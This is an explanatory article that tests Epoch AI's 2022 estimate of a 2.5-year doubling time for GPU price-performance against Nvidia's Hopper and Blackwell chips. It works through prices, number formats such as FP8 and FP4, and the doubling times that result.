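# Epoch AI's 2022 estimate of GPU price-performance, checked against Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips

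## What the 2022 report measured and found

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip, originally designed to draw computer graphics, that performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training and running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that this work suits a GPU better than the central processor (CPU) of an ordinary computer. A chip's speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions or multiplications it can do each second. Its price-performance is its FLOP/s divided by its price in dollars.

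In June 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that GPU price-performance had doubled about every 2.5 years since 2006. Epoch AI's overview *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, still gives a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years.

Forecasters care about price-performance because a developer's budget, multiplied by price-performance, gives the amount of computation the developer can buy. Epoch AI estimates that chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of all spending at the leading AI companies whose spending breakdowns have been published or leaked in some form. The best-known forecast that uses price-performance is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system about as capable as a person, and then when somebody could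 afford it. Small differences in the doubling time of price-performance greatly affect such a forecast. Over 20 years, computation per dollar grows 256-fold if it doubles every 2.5 years, but only 16-fold if it doubles every 5 years.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's estimate of the price of computation was close. The big error was in another input, algorithmic progress, which is the rate at which researchers learn to train the same model with less computation. Cotra estimated it at about 30% a year, and later data suggest about 200%.

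### How a doubling time comes out of a scatter of chips

Suppose price-performance grows by the same percentage every year. Plotted against time it makes a curve that gets steeper and steeper, but its logarithm makes a straight line. So Hobbhahn and Besiroglu took the logarithm of each GPU's price-performance, plotted it against the release date, and fitted a line:

log₁₀(price-performance) = a + b × year

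The slope b is the number of factors of ten gained per year. Doubling means gaining log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, so

doubling time = 0.301 ÷ b

For the whole dataset, the slope was 0.122, which gives a doubling time of 2.46 years (calculated from the unrounded slope). This is equivalent to growth of about 32.5% a year (2^(1/2.46) ≈ 1.325). At that rate, price-performance rises tenfold in a little over 8 years and about 68-fold over the 15 years that the data cover.

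With only two chips to compare, the line simply runs through both points, and the formula becomes

doubling time = years between them × ln 2 ÷ ln(growth factor)

where the growth factor is the later chip's price-performance divided by the earlier one's. This version is handy for checking new chips, but it has a weakness that the fitted line does not share to the same degree: one unusually cheap or expensive chip can change the answer completely.

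### The data

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu merged two older datasets. The Median Group, a research group, compiled the first in 2018, with figures for 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs. The second came from *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019), in which Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues tried to record every CPU and GPU that Intel, AMD and Nvidia had released since January 2000. This dataset contains 1,929 GPUs and 2,102 CPUs, though Hobbhahn and Besiroglu mistakenly describe it as more than 4,000 GPUs. They took price-performance data for 413 GPUs from it.

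The two lists contain 636 entries in total. Epoch removed duplicates and counted near-identical versions of a product, such as Nvidia's Tesla K40c and K40d, as one GPU. It also dropped GPUs released before 2006, because they predate the software and hardware that let people use GPUs for general computing, and because Epoch could find no official FLOP/s figures to check the data against for most of them. That left 470 GPUs, released between 2006 and 2021.

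Epoch AI measured speed in FP32, a format that stores each number in 32 bits. This measure excludes tensor cores, the matrix-multiplication units Nvidia has built into its chips since 2017, and the shorter number formats that AI developers increasingly prefer.

Most of the 470 GPUs were not data-center chips. Sun and colleagues collected products of every class, including gaming cards, and too few data-center GPUs exist to fill such a list. Del Sozzo and colleagues tried to cover Nvidia's data-center line from the mid-2000s through 2025. Their list had 102 GPUs, and they could not find a usable price for roughly a third of them.

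A few other features of the data bear on any later comparison:

- Hobbhahn and Besiroglu mention no adjustment for inflation. If their prices are in the dollars of each release year, and inflation ran at 2%, the same data in constant dollars would give a doubling time of about 2.3 years.
- They do not specify whether "price" means the launch price or what shops charged later. They could not publish the merged data either, only the code behind the charts, so outsiders cannot look up individual prices.
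- Sun and colleagues recorded base clock speeds, the rate a chip can keep up indefinitely. Nvidia's specification sheets use the higher boost clock. Comparing a base-clock figure for an old chip with a boost-clock figure for a new one would make progress look faster than it was.

Epoch AI ran one check for a skewed sample. It compared the speed trend in all 1,848 GPUs with a known speed to the trend in the much smaller set that also had a known price. The two trends matched closely, although the GPUs with prices tended to be more powerful.

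### The results

The table gives the four main estimates. The 95% interval is the range of doubling times compatible with the scatter of the points around the line. It does not account for errors in the prices or for the choice of chips.

| GPUs | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 | 32.5% |
| Used in machine learning, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 | 39.8% |
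| Best of each month, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 | 26.5% |
| All with FP16 data | 91 | 2.30 years | 1.69 to 3.62 | 35.2% |

Epoch AI identified machine-learning GPUs by going through 75 papers that introduced milestone AI models and noting the hardware. This turned up 42 GPUs, 26 of which were in the dataset. Price-performance improved faster for those 26 than for the rest, but with so few chips, the confidence interval for their doubling time is wide and easily includes 2.46 years.

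"Best of each month" means the GPU with the highest price-performance, which isn't necessarily the fastest. These GPUs improved more slowly than GPUs in general, and Epoch AI calls the difference statistically significant, although the two intervals overlap a little. *Predicting GPU Performance*, Epoch AI's follow-up from later in 2022, found a similar gap in raw speed. Epoch AI's best guess there was that leading chips had become harder to improve while middling ones were still catching up.

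The FP16 row covers 16-bit numbers (the report's text gives a doubling time of 2.32 years and its tables give 2.30). Epoch AI found no significant difference between FP16 and FP32, so it used FP32, for which it had five times as many chips. This was a reasonable way to get a precise number, but the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two formats improved at the same rate, because the FP16 interval runs from 21% to 51% a year.

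Speed, ignoring price, doubled every 2.31 years across the 470 GPUs, barely faster than speed per dollar. The gap between the two trends implies that the typical price of a new GPU rose by a little under 2% a year. Nvidia's flagship data-center chips rose in price much faster. Epoch AI lists release prices of $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, a rise of about 35% a year. The 2022 trend was fitted mostly to other kinds of card, so it contains very little information about price increases for these chips.

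### Why the authors settled on 2.5 years

Epoch AI preferred the figure for all GPUs to the faster one for GPUs that AI researchers had used, because the faster figure probably reflects both improvements in hardware and a shift by laboratories towards better chips. The older machine-learning GPUs had about average price-performance, while the newer ones were near the top. If laboratories had been spending more over time to get the best hardware, the chips they used would have improved faster than GPUs in general, even if the underlying technology had not sped up. A laboratory can move from average to excellent hardware only once, and after that its price-performance can grow only as fast as the hardware's does.

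This is a good reason to distrust 2.07 years as a long-run doubling time. It does not show that AI chips and gaming cards must improve at the same speed, and a sample of 26 chips was too small to determine whether they do.

Epoch AI also judged a doubling time below 2 years or above 3 years implausible given the data. All four central estimates fall between those limits, but the intervals for the three smaller groups extend beyond them, ranging from 1.54 to 3.62 years, so the confidence rests almost entirely on the full set of 470 GPUs. This judgment covers GPUs of all kinds, in FP32, over those 15 years, so a doubling time of 1.7 years for data-center chips in a shorter format would not contradict it.

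### How it compared with earlier estimates

Before 2022, estimates of how fast GPU price-performance was improving varied widely. The slowest of the prominent ones came from Asya Bergal's *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), published by AI Impacts. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu list Bergal's FP32 result as a doubling every 4.4 years, or tenfold in 14.7. Bergal's headline figure was slower, at tenfold in about 17 years, or a doubling every 5.1. It used the prices at which shops and resellers later sold the cards. Using release prices instead, Bergal got tenfold in 12.5 years, or a doubling every 3.8.

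Part of the gap comes from method. Bergal followed the cheapest computation on the market at any given time, while Epoch's main estimate follows the average GPU. Epoch's own "best of each month" group also improved more slowly than its main estimate. Bergal's preferred price data start in 2011, so they miss the first years of Epoch's dataset. Inflation cannot explain the gap, because Bergal adjusted for it, and the adjustment makes progress look faster.

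At the other extreme, the Median Group had found in 2018 that price-performance doubled every 1.5 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found problems in that group's estimates and reported them, and the group made corrections. Over 15 years, doubling every 1.5 years gives a thousandfold improvement, while doubling every 4.4 years gives about an elevenfold one.

Epoch's estimate almost exactly matched Cotra's assumption of 2.5 years, but the two covered different periods. Cotra was describing the years around 2025, and believed that the doubling time from 2008 to 2018 had been longer, about 3 to 4 years. The Epoch data therefore supported Cotra's number for the future, but suggested that price-performance had recently improved faster than Cotra thought. Cotra also counted the total computation a dollar buys, while Epoch counted speed per dollar, but the two grow at the same rate if the length of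 time chips stay in use doesn't change.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also compared their result with Moore's law and Huang's law, neither of which concerns price. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They treated it as a doubling of FLOP/s every two years, or 41% growth a year, and found that GPU price-performance improved slightly more slowly. Huang's law is named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who spoke of a 25-fold improvement every five years. That is a doubling every 1.08 years, far faster than any trend in the Epoch data.

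Nvidia has since extended the claim to a thousandfold gain between 2016 and 2024, a doubling every 0.8 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this compares the peak speeds of only five chips or chip generations, the first measured with 16-bit numbers and the last with 4-bit ones. Some of the gain therefore comes from less precise arithmetic, and developers cannot keep removing bits indefinitely.

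### A description of the past

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu stated in a footnote that they were describing the recent historical trend and did not attempt to project it. The price-performance of a chip from 2022 or later can therefore show whether the trend continued, but not that their estimate for 2006 to 2021 was wrong.

Epoch AI's follow-up mainly projected GPU speed. Its model has transistors reaching their minimum size around 2030 and designers running out of room to add processor cores around 2033. On that basis, Epoch AI expected the FP32 speed of top GPUs, without tensor cores, to level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

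## Choosing the price and the number format

Anyone who tests the 2.5-year trend on newer chips has to choose a price and a number format in which to measure speed. Nvidia's recent data-center chips have no public list price, and a single chip's speed can vary 30-fold between formats.

### Which price

Epoch AI notes that the DGX A100, an eight-GPU server that cost $199,000 in 2020, may have been the last flagship AI product for which Nvidia published a list price. Buyers now mostly negotiate prices in private, so a "launch price" is usually a reconstruction. Epoch AI takes the release prices in its hardware database from catalogs, news reports and other documents. It lists the H100, the main chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, at $34,000.

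Epoch AI also estimates what buyers actually paid in its model of chip sales, which puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. The best direct evidence is Jensen Huang's statement in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Both of his totals look rounded, and when Epoch AI worked backwards from Nvidia's reported revenue, it got an average closer to $30,000. These averages also include the H200, a version with more memory that probably cost more, so the price of the H100 itself may have fallen faster than Epoch AI estimates.

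Another approach is to divide the price of an eight-GPU server by eight. Epoch AI did this in one comparison of leading chips, so that every GPU's price would cover the same kinds of equipment. The result is closer to the cost of a working system, since nobody can use an H100 without a server. But it includes processors, networking and other parts whose prices have little to do with progress in GPUs. In 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that an H100 server cost about $270,000, including $195,000 for the eight GPUs. That is about $34,000 per GPU with the rest of the server and $24,000 without it. The higher figure matches the release price in Epoch's database, which is a good reason not to compare that price with the price of a bare Blackwell chip.

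Mixing prices in this way can distort the result. An H100 at $26,000 has 31% better price-performance than one at $34,000. That is about 0.39 of a doubling, or roughly a year of progress on the 2022 trend. If the price used for the older chip is too high, later progress looks faster than it was.

Epoch AI plotted each GPU at its release date in its 2022 trend, so the closest test compares prices from around each chip's release. Using the H100's 2025 price would instead measure how much a buyer in 2025 gained by choosing a Blackwell chip over an H100. Neither price includes electricity or cooling, which Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also leaves out.

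Inflation matters less. Adjusting for it raised annual growth from 45% to 49% in Epoch AI's data on chips sold from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI made that adjustment with the consumer price index, which reflects what else a dollar could buy. Its server comparison used a producer price index for the data industry, which tracks what businesses in that industry charge. The two indexes can diverge, so a comparison should use only one. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu mention no adjustment, so nominal dollars are the natural choice for checking their figure.

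All these prices include Nvidia's profit, which is large. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, an early Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to make. At a gross margin of 80%, it would sell for $32,000. If competition pushed the margin down to 60%, the same chip would sell for $16,000, and its price-performance would double without any improvement in the technology. (Nvidia's real margin on Blackwell is probably lower than the chip-level figure, Epoch AI cautions, because it sells most of these chips inside larger assemblies.)

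Google's TPU v6e, a chip Google designed mainly for its own use, shows how much the choice of price can matter. In the sales data it delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, a B300 chip sold together with an Nvidia processor. But Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300 at what Nvidia charges customers, so some of the gap is Nvidia's margin. A forecaster who wants to know how much computation a budget will buy should use the market price, which includes the margin. The market price is a less reliable measure of how fast chip engineering is improving, because shortages can raise it while chips are getting better and price wars can lower it when they aren't.

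### Why fewer bits make a chip faster

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign. Some bits hold the exponent, which sets the range of sizes the format covers, and the rest hold the digits, which set the precision. FP32 uses 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the digits. The FP4 format in Nvidia's chips uses 2 bits for the exponent and 1 for the digits, so it can store only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

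A chip multiplies two numbers much as in long multiplication, multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other. The circuit therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. FP32 has 24 significant binary digits and FP16 has 11, including a leading 1 that the format does not need to store, so one multiplication takes 576 one-bit products in FP32 and 121 in FP16. Several FP16 multipliers fit in the space of one FP32 multiplier.

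Halving the bits still only roughly doubles the speed, because the rest of the chip does not shrink as much. At a given bit rate, wires and memory can carry only twice as many 16-bit numbers as 32-bit ones. Tensor cores also add up the products in higher precision, even when the inputs have very few bits.

Tensor cores provide a separate gain. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the first tensor cores multiplied two four-by-four grids of FP16 numbers and added a third grid, doing 64 multiplications and 64 additions in one cycle. The chip fetches each number once and uses it in four multiplications, and it needs far fewer instructions for the same arithmetic. This saves space and time, but only for matrix multiplication.

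The H100 shows both effects. Its ordinary cores reach 67 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) in FP32. Its tensor cores reach about 495 in TF32, a 19-bit format that can stand in for FP32 in matrix multiplication. Their speed doubles to 989 in FP16 and again to 1,979 in FP8.

In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the average speedup over the same chip's FP32 speed was about 5 times for TF32, 8 times for FP16 and 13 times for INT8, an 8-bit format for whole numbers. On the H100, it was about 7, 15 and 30 times, respectively. These measurements predate Blackwell and combine the effects of shorter numbers, tensor cores and other design changes. An eightfold speedup is three doublings, or 7.5 years of progress on the 2022 trend, so comparing an old chip in FP32 with a new one in FP16 would include a large gain from the change of format.

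The format can also change which chip looks best. In the same 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX gaming card had the best FP32 price-performance, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times better in a 4-bit format.

### Comparing chips across formats

Total Processing Performance (TPP) is an attempt to put different formats on one scale. It is the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. US export controls on AI chips use it, and so does Epoch's sales analysis. For the H100, with speeds in teraFLOP/s:

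FP16: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

FP8: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The H100 does twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in FP16, but each counts for half as much, so halving the bits alone doesn't raise its TPP. Using tensor cores does, since the H100's ordinary FP32 speed gives a TPP of only 67 × 32, or about 2,100.

The table gives speeds per GPU in teraFLOP/s, based on Nvidia's specifications for eight-GPU boards and for the H100. The B300 is the later version of Blackwell. Chips in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems are rated about 10% higher.

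| Format | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 67 | 75 | 75 |
| FP16, tensor cores | 989 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| FP8, tensor cores | 1,979 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| FP4, tensor cores | not supported | 9,000 | 13,500 |
| Highest TPP | 15,800 | 36,000 | 54,000 |

The result depends mostly on the choice of number format. The B200 is 12% faster than the H100 in FP32 and about 2.3 times as fast in FP16 or FP8, and its FP4 speed is about 4.5 times the H100's FP8 speed. A strict repeat of the 2022 measurement would use FP32 and miss nearly everything Nvidia has improved for AI.

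Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but the B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so its TPP is 36,000 in FP8 and 54,000 in FP4. Nvidia redesigned the tensor cores to favor its own FP4 format at the expense of others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. In INT8, an eight-GPU B300 board is less than a twentieth as fast as a B200 board. The extra TPP only helps developers who can use FP4.

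All the tensor-core speeds in the table are dense speeds, meaning the chip performs every multiplication. Nvidia often advertises sparse speeds, which are usually twice as high but apply only if at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero, so the chip can skip them. Nvidia's product page for the H100 lists 3,958 teraFLOP/s for FP8 with an asterisk, and a footnote in the datasheet gives the speed without sparsity as half that. Comparing one chip's dense speed with another's sparse speed adds a false doubling, equal to 2.5 years of progress on the 2022 trend.

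Dense and sparse speeds are easy to mix up. For the B300 board, Nvidia lists both speeds in FP4 (144 petaFLOP/s sparse and 108 dense) but only the sparse speed in FP8 (72). The dense FP8 speed is 36, so dense FP4 is three times as fast as dense FP8, but dividing 108 by 72 gives a ratio of only 1.5. Tom's Hardware listed a dense FP8 speed of 4.5 petaFLOP/s for the B200 next to a sparse speed of 10 for the B300, which exaggerates the improvement.

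### When a low-precision operation counts as much

An FP4 operation is a fair substitute for an FP8 or FP16 one if the resulting model is about as good after about the same number of operations. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes BF16, a 16-bit format with the range of FP32, as standard practice for training, and FP8 and FP4 as options with larger benefits and risks. FP8 training has become common despite the risks. DeepSeek used it for its V3 model, and in 2025 Nvidia called it widely adopted.

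FP4 is harder because so few values are available. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, compensates by giving every block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which raises the storage needed to about 4.5 bits per number. For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in NVFP4 and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did worse on coding, with 56.7% against 59.5%, which Nvidia suspects is noise. Its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher by the end.

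Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so closing a 1% gap in loss can take much more than 1% extra computation, which reduces the speed advantage of FP4.

Nvidia later used the method to train a much larger model, with 550 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports an average loss gap below 0.4% relative to BF16. The researchers measured this gap by switching copies of the partly trained model to BF16 at three points and training them a little further. This is weaker evidence than a second full run in BF16, because any lasting harm from the earlier FP4 training would also be present in the BF16 copies.

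*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, reports a gap of 0.94% with Nvidia's method and 0.59% with an improved one. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared several methods on two models over a trillion tokens. The best method ended with gaps of just under 1.2% and 0.81%. When they put every layer of the smaller model into FP4, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the methods also did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests of FP4 training can rank methods wrongly.

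The successful runs therefore kept about 15% of the network, along with some other parts, in higher precision, which limits the speedup. If 15% of the arithmetic stays in BF16 and the rest moves from FP8 to FP4, a job on a B300 would take 0.85 ÷ 3 + 0.15 × 2 ≈ 0.58 times as long as it would entirely in FP8. That is a speedup of 1.7, compared with 3 if all the arithmetic moved to FP4. On a B200, the speedup would be about 1.4, compared with 2.

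The case for FP4 is stronger for running a finished model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the same model in BF16 and NVFP4. The model scored 52.2% in both formats on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Its NVFP4 score was 1.1 percentage points lower than its BF16 score on a set of hard science questions and 2.4 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line, but 1.9 points higher on GDPval, a test of professional tasks.

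However, a model with 4-bit weights does not necessarily use 4-bit arithmetic. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek rounded many of its V4 model's weights to FP4 but converted them back to FP8 before multiplying. This saves memory, but the multiplication still runs at FP8 speed.

Dense FP8 is the fairest single basis for comparing Hopper with Blackwell. Both generations support it, developers train large models in it, and FP16 gives practically the same ratio between the chips. Using Blackwell's FP4 speed instead gives an upper estimate, which is more realistic for running models than for training them.

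The gain from switching formats is also hard to repeat. In November 2026, Epoch AI judged that developers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025, and that there was little or no room to go below the 8-bit and 4-bit formats now in use. A growth rate that includes the move from FP8 to FP4 is therefore a poor guide to later growth.

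## Working the test for Hopper and Blackwell

Five Nvidia data-center chips cover 2016 to 2025. The P100 came out before tensor cores existed, and the A100 was the last flagship before Hopper. The H100 is a Hopper chip, and the GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell chips.

The P100's launch price of $5,699 comes from TechPowerUp, an online database of graphics cards, and the A100's release price of $15,000 comes from Epoch AI's hardware database. For the H100, the table uses the $30,000 that Epoch AI estimates buyers paid in 2023, rather than the $34,000 release price, which looks more like a share of a whole server's price. The Blackwell prices come from Epoch AI's table of chip sales. They are near the middle of the ranges in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which are $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300.

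The speeds come from Nvidia, but the Blackwell ones have to be converted because Nvidia rates a rack of 72 GPUs and mostly lists sparse speeds. A GB200 rack has a sparse FP16 speed of 360 petaFLOP/s, twice its dense speed, so one GPU has a dense speed of 360 ÷ 72 ÷ 2 = 2.5 petaFLOP/s, or 2,500 teraFLOP/s. For FP4, Nvidia lists dense speeds of 720 petaFLOP/s for the GB200 rack and 1,080 for the GB300 rack.

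| Chip | First available | Price | FP32, ordinary cores | FP16 | 8-bit | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | June 2016 | $5,699 | 9.3 | 18.7 | none | none |
| A100 | May 2020 | $15,000 | 19.5 | 312 | 624 | none |
| H100 | October 2022 | $30,000 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | none |
| GB200 | Late 2024 | $37,000 | 80 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| GB300 | Mid-2025 | $43,000 | 80 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

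Speeds are dense and in teraFLOP/s. The A100's 8-bit speed is for whole numbers (INT8) because the chip doesn't support FP8. The P100 figures are for the PCIe version, and its FP16 speed comes from non-tensor cores. Nvidia gives the GB300 rack's FP32 speed as 6 petaFLOP/s, which is presumably the GB200 rack's 5.76 rounded up.

If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, it grows by a factor of 2^(years ÷ 2.5). The GB200 arrived about 2.1 years after the H100 and the GB300 about 2.7 years after it, so the trend predicts:

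GB200: 2^(2.1 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 1.8 times the H100's price-performance

GB300: 2^(2.7 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 2.1 times

### The 2022 measure, FP32

On the measure that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used, Nvidia's data-center chips have hardly improved in nine years:

P100: 9.3 trillion ÷ 5,699 ≈ 1.63 billion FLOP/s per dollar

GB300: 80 trillion ÷ 43,000 ≈ 1.86 billion FLOP/s per dollar

That is a gain of 14%, whereas the trend predicts a 12-fold gain. At this rate, price-performance would take about 48 years to double. Adjusting for inflation raises the gain to roughly 1.6-fold, still far below the trend. FP32 price-performance is 3% lower for the GB200 than for the H100, and 17% lower for the GB300.

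These results mean that the 2022 trend in FP32 performance per dollar never described this line of chips and must have come from other products. Hardly anybody buys a GB300 for its ordinary FP32 cores, so the results don't show that progress in AI chips has stopped.

Gaming cards made up much of the original data, so they are the obvious ones to check. Nvidia launched the RTX 3090 in September 2020 at $1,499, the RTX 4090 in October 2022 at $1,599 and the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at $1,999. Their peak FP32 speeds are 35.6, 82.6 and 104.8 teraFLOP/s. Dividing speed by price gives 23.7, 51.7 and 52.4 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

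Price-performance rose 2.2-fold in the first step, which took about two years, a doubling every 1.8 years. It rose less than 2% in the second, which took 2.3 years. Over the whole period, it doubled every 3.8 years, leaving the 5090 well short of the 3.3-fold gain expected from the trend. These three are among the most expensive gaming cards of their generations, so they may not represent the cheaper cards that make up most of Epoch's dataset. Still, the 5090 offers about 28 times as much FP32 speed per dollar as the GB300, which suggests that FP32 speed has little to do with the price of a data-center chip.

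### From Hopper to Blackwell in FP8

Dense FP8 is a better test, for the reasons given earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also uses dense 8-bit speed to convert other chips into "H100 equivalents".

Both Blackwell chips are 5,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 2.53 times as fast as the H100 in FP8. Dividing by the increase in price gives the gain per dollar:

GB200: 2.53 ÷ (37,000 ÷ 30,000) ≈ 2.05

GB300: 2.53 ÷ (43,000 ÷ 30,000) ≈ 1.76

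The GB200 is somewhat above the trend and the GB300 somewhat below it. As doubling times:

GB200: 2.1 × 0.693 ÷ ln 2.05 ≈ 2.0 years

GB300: 2.7 × 0.693 ÷ ln 1.76 ≈ 3.3 years

The GB200 price covers part of a system that also contains an Nvidia CPU, while the H100 price is for a GPU alone. Using the standalone B200 instead makes little difference to the comparison. Jensen Huang said in March 2024 that the B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000, and at $35,000 it has 1.95 times the H100's FP8 price-performance.

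Epoch AI's own figures seem to favor the GB300. On a scale where 1 is an H100 at its 2025 price, price-performance was 0.80 for the H100 in early 2023, 1.72 for the GB200 in late 2024 and 2.30 for the GB300 in mid-2025. The GB300's price-performance was 2.30 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 2.9 times the H100's in early 2023, a gain far above the trend.

But these figures use TPP (speed multiplied by bits), and take whichever format gives the highest result. For the GB300 that format is FP4:

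FP4: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000

FP8: 5,000 × 8 = 40,000

The GB200 scores 40,000 in both FP4 and FP8, so the GB300's entire lead in TPP comes from FP4. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* likewise describes the GB300's FP8 and 16-bit speeds as unchanged from the GB200. Counting only FP8 cuts the GB300's score by a third and lowers the gain over the H100 from 2.9 times to 1.9 times.

This is still a little higher than the 1.76 calculated above, mostly because Epoch AI adjusts it for inflation. The 2022 trend apparently isn't adjusted, so 1.76 is the better number to compare with it.

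In FP8, the GB300 delivers 14% less speed per dollar than the GB200, but it has about 50% more memory. Epoch AI thinks memory is probably the main reason the GB300 costs more, and estimates that the extra memory adds about $6,000 to the price. FLOP/s per dollar includes that $6,000 but doesn't measure the benefit of more memory, though many AI workloads depend heavily on it.

The table shows the gain per dollar over the H100 on each way of counting, at the prices in the first table.

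| Measure | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the 2.5-year trend | 1.79 | 2.11 |
| FP32, ordinary cores | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| FP16 or FP8 | 2.05 | 1.76 |
| Highest TPP | 2.05 | 2.64 |
| FP4 speed against the H100's FP8 speed | 4.10 | 5.29 |

The last row implies a doubling time of about 1.1 years for the GB300, but it treats an FP4 operation as equal to an FP8 one. Using TPP instead gives a doubling time of 1.9 years. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview of AI chips describes Blackwell as continuing the 2.5-year pattern, which fits only the FP8 row.

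### How much the H100's price matters

All of this depends on $30,000 being the right price for an H100. The next table repeats the FP8 calculation with two other prices.

| H100 price | Gain to GB200 | Doubling time | Gain to GB300 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $26,000 | 1.78 | 2.5 years | 1.53 | 4.4 years |
| $30,000 | 2.05 | 2.0 years | 1.76 | 3.3 years |
| $34,000 | 2.32 | 1.7 years | 2.00 | 2.7 years |

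Neither alternative is as good as $30,000, since the lower price is from 2025 and the higher one probably includes server parts.

It is more sensible to compare whole servers. According to SemiAnalysis estimates collected by Epoch AI, a GB200 rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while an H100 server costs about $34,000 per GPU. At these prices, the GB200's FP8 performance per dollar is 1.8 to 1.9 times the H100's, almost exactly the gain expected from the trend.

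The Blackwell prices are about as uncertain as the H100's. With the H100's price held at $30,000, the GB200 price range in Epoch's *Methodology* gives doubling times of 1.7 to 2.5 years, and the GB300 range gives 2.7 to 4.3 years.

Blackwell's gain in price-performance is smaller at asking prices. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives median asking prices of $68,035 per GPU for a new eight-GPU B300 server and $40,555 for a new H100 one. The B300 is 2.27 times as fast in FP8 and costs 1.68 times as much, so a buyer gets 1.35 times the speed per dollar. This comparison can't test the trend because both chips were on sale at the same time. Large customers also pay much less than these prices. But the comparison suggests that someone buying a single server gains less from Blackwell than the estimates for large buyers imply.

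### The 37-fold and 17-fold gains

Epoch AI has also published two comparisons that start from the P100, and both imply much faster progress. In the first, Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, with about 200 times the performance at 5.5 times the price. Over nine years, that means cost-effectiveness doubled about every 1.7 years (9 × 0.693 ÷ ln 37 ≈ 1.7).

The 200-fold gain in performance is a ratio of TPPs. The P100's is 18.7 × 16 ≈ 299, and 60,000 ÷ 299 ≈ 200. So the comparison includes the GB300's extra FP4 speed, and without it the 37-fold gain becomes about 25-fold. The price ratio is also adjusted for inflation. In the dollars of each chip's release year, the GB300 costs 7.5 times as much as the P100, not 5.5 times. With FP16 on both sides and no adjustment for inflation:

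speed: 2,500 ÷ 18.7 ≈ 134

price: 43,000 ÷ 5,699 ≈ 7.5

gain: 134 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 18

This is a doubling every 2.2 years. About half of the 37-fold gain thus comes from FP4 and inflation.

The second comparison is in Epoch AI's overview, where the H100 ($34,000) provides 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 ($5,700). Over 6.3 years, that is a doubling every 1.5 years. The overview does not name the number formats, but its figures fit FP8 for the H100 and FP16 for the P100. A 17-fold gain at six times the price requires a chip about 100 times as fast. The H100's FP8 speed is 106 times the P100's FP16 speed, while its FP16 speed is only 53 times as high.

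Epoch AI's hardware database has a field for a chip's fastest speed in any format of 8 bits or more, and this field would pair exactly those two speeds. (The H100's FP16 speed is also 106 times the P100's FP32 speed, so that pairing is possible too. It would halve the bits just the same.)

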